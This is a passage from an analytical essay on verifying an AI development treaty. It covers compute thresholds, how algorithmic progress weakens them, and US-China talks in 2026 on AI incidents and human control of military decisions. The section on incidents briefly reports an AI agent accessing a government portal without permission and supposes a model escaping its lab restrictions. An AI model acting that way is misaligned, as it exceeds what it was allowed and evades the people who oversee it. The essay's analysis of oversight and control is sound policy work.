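- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a registered facility that monitors can check.
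- Governments must stop research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

These limits are very strict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 20 times the maximum. People could keep using existing models that were judged safe, but no company could legally train another GPT-4 with the methods of 2023.

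The limit on chips and the limit on training reinforce each other. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. The table shows how long different groups of chips would need, at that rate, to reach two of the treaty's thresholds.

| Chips | Time to 10²² operations (must declare) | Time to 10²⁴ operations (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
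| 16 H100s, the largest unregistered group | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 81,000 H100s, about the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site | 5 minutes | 9 hours |

A small unregistered group could do little harm at first, since it would need five years to break the main limit. But a large registered site could break it in a working day, which would make even weekly visits useless. Monitors would need a continuous record of what the chips were doing, or chips that cannot run a large training job without permission.

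The treaty also depends on finding nearly all the chips. Suppose the world has the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors lose track of only 0.1% of them. If one government secretly collected those 10,000 chips, it could reach the forbidden level in about three days. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments could track new ones from the start. Satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers could help find the old ones. But smugglers already move Nvidia chips across borders, and a state that expected superintelligence to be decisive would try much harder than smugglers do.

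Even so, MIRI's draft has the clearest threshold of any of these texts. Officials in Beijing and Washington could look at the same log of operations and agree on whether someone had broken the treaty, even if they never agreed on whether a model was "vastly better" than people.

### How a fixed limit lets in stronger models

The number of operations stays the same, but what a developer can do with them doesn't. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If C is the legal limit and h is the halving time in months, then after t months a run at the limit produces a model as good as one that would originally have taken

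C × 2^(t/h)

operations. With h at eight months, this grows a hundredfold in about 53 months. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then admit models as strong as those that 10²⁶ operations would have produced when the treaty began, a level well beyond GPT-4.

The monitoring thresholds weaken at the same rate. After 53 months, a run of 10²² operations would achieve as much as one of 10²⁴ did at the start. Sixteen unregistered chips could complete the smaller run in 18 days, while the larger one would have taken them five years. The treaty would no longer effectively limit small clusters, even if everyone complied with it.

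Epoch AI's estimate of the halving time ranges from five to 14 months, so the hundredfold gain could take between 33 and 93 months. METR's study of Anthropic suggests a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress in general. If AI sped up algorithmic improvement by the same factor, an eight-month halving time would fall to under five months, and the hundredfold gain would take about 31 months.

To keep blocking equally capable models, a legislature would have to halve the compute limit each time the compute needed to train them halved. Developers would oppose each reduction, and after enough reductions the law would cover computers owned by universities and small businesses.

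MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well. If nobody finds better training methods, h becomes very long and the limit holds. The logic is sound, but research is much harder to check than a data centre, which needs a power supply, because a new training method may need only a few researchers and some small experiments. Governments would also have to tell scientists what they may not study, which they have done for nuclear weapons but rarely for a subject with so many civilian uses.

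The formula probably overstates how fast the limit would loosen under a real treaty. Epoch AI measured progress in years when companies could test ideas at ever larger scale. Some methods help only in big training runs, so researchers would learn less if those runs were banned. But the formula also leaves out ways to strengthen a model without more training, such as letting it work longer on each problem, and distillation, in which a model trained in a small, legal run could acquire abilities from a large model trained before the treaty. A treaty would benefit from a set date for reviewing the limit and an agency with the power to lower it.

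### Beijing, May 2026

Governments are far from agreeing to a treaty of this kind. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither commitment requires anyone to limit a model.

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the most urgent AI issue was hacking. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, attributes part of the momentum on this issue to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, but then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyberattack tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Lee thought this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication.

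The summit produced a promise of further talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). It produced no signed text on AI (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan, 2026).

The two governments did agree to call their whole relationship one of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the meeting and found that they meant different things by it. Washington promoted business deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help two leaders get through a summit, but it would be dangerous in a rule about when to stop a training run.

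### Washington, September 2026

US and Chinese officials met in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the two countries' first AI dialogue, held as part of their regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

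Each government published its own statement at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
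| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's change of name, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

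The difference between "SI incident" in the American text and "AI incident" in the Chinese text has no practical effect for now, because official American documents use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. That could change if Congress eventually reserved the term for models far beyond human ability. An SI incident would then be very rare, while an AI incident could still happen every week.

The wording has already caused a misunderstanding. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in the United States that the administration had established a dialogue with China "on SI". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted him and explained the abbreviation in brackets as "superintelligence" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A reader in Moscow could reasonably conclude that the two leading AI powers had begun private talks about a machine that might overturn the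 nuclear balance.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set limits on the dialogue soon after the summit. Stan reports that Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to talking but that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Read literally, this rules out an international body with the power to inspect data centres, which MIRI's treaty and most other verified agreements would need. It leaves open a deal in which the two countries inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles.

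### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, three days after the US government tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) relays several agencies' reports of the day. Before the meeting, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. According to the Chinese embassy, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The embassy's account contains no specific new rules.

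Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed on two rules: people must always be "involved" when SI makes a military decision, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

The two rules differ. Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time. Such a gun breaks the first rule because no person decides when it fires, but it may comply with the second if shooting down one missile isn't a "major" action. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer switched the system on that morning.

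The 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about human control of nuclear weapons was narrower, and clearer because a nuclear launch is easy to define. If the Shenzhen understanding holds, it extends the principle to conventional war. It also avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, because it concerns who makes a decision, regardless of how capable the machine is. Compliance is hard to verify, because a foreign government that sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program gave the order.

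Trump apparently acknowledged that the leaders had left the details open. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that "we didn't get into the definition". In the body of the article, "the definition" refers to "minimum", but the summary at the top of the page suggests it refers to superintelligence. The remark deserves some caution because the Reuters report on AsiaOne doesn't include it, but it fits everything else the two governments have published.

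### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the part of these agreements most likely to matter soon. It would be triggered by observed effects, but the governments haven't named those effects. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it, or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up.

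The nuclear precedent is more specific because it includes a kind of event, a level of danger and a deadline. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war.

An AI version would have to specify which incidents a country must report. In June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. This was a serious failure of control, but it harmed neither the United States nor China, so it isn't obvious that Washington would have had to report it to Beijing. A model that escaped its restrictions inside a laboratory and did no damage would be an even harder case. Reporting it might provide the most useful warning of all, but it would also reveal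 to a rival what the model can do.

It may also be unclear whether criminals' use of AI counts as an incident. If hackers in China used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Washington might call it an AI incident, while Beijing called it an ordinary crime. A company may also know about a failure for weeks before its government does, so a duty to notify the other side "immediately" would have little effect unless domestic law also made companies report quickly.

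A modest definition could cover any event in which an AI system, acting outside its operator's instructions, gains access to computers or weapons in the other country. Each government would have to notify the other within, say, 24 hours of learning of such an event. The definition would leave out most laboratory failures and all crime, but both sides could apply it without agreeing on what superintelligence is. Notification would also address the most dangerous misunderstanding, in which one country mistakes a runaway program for an attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
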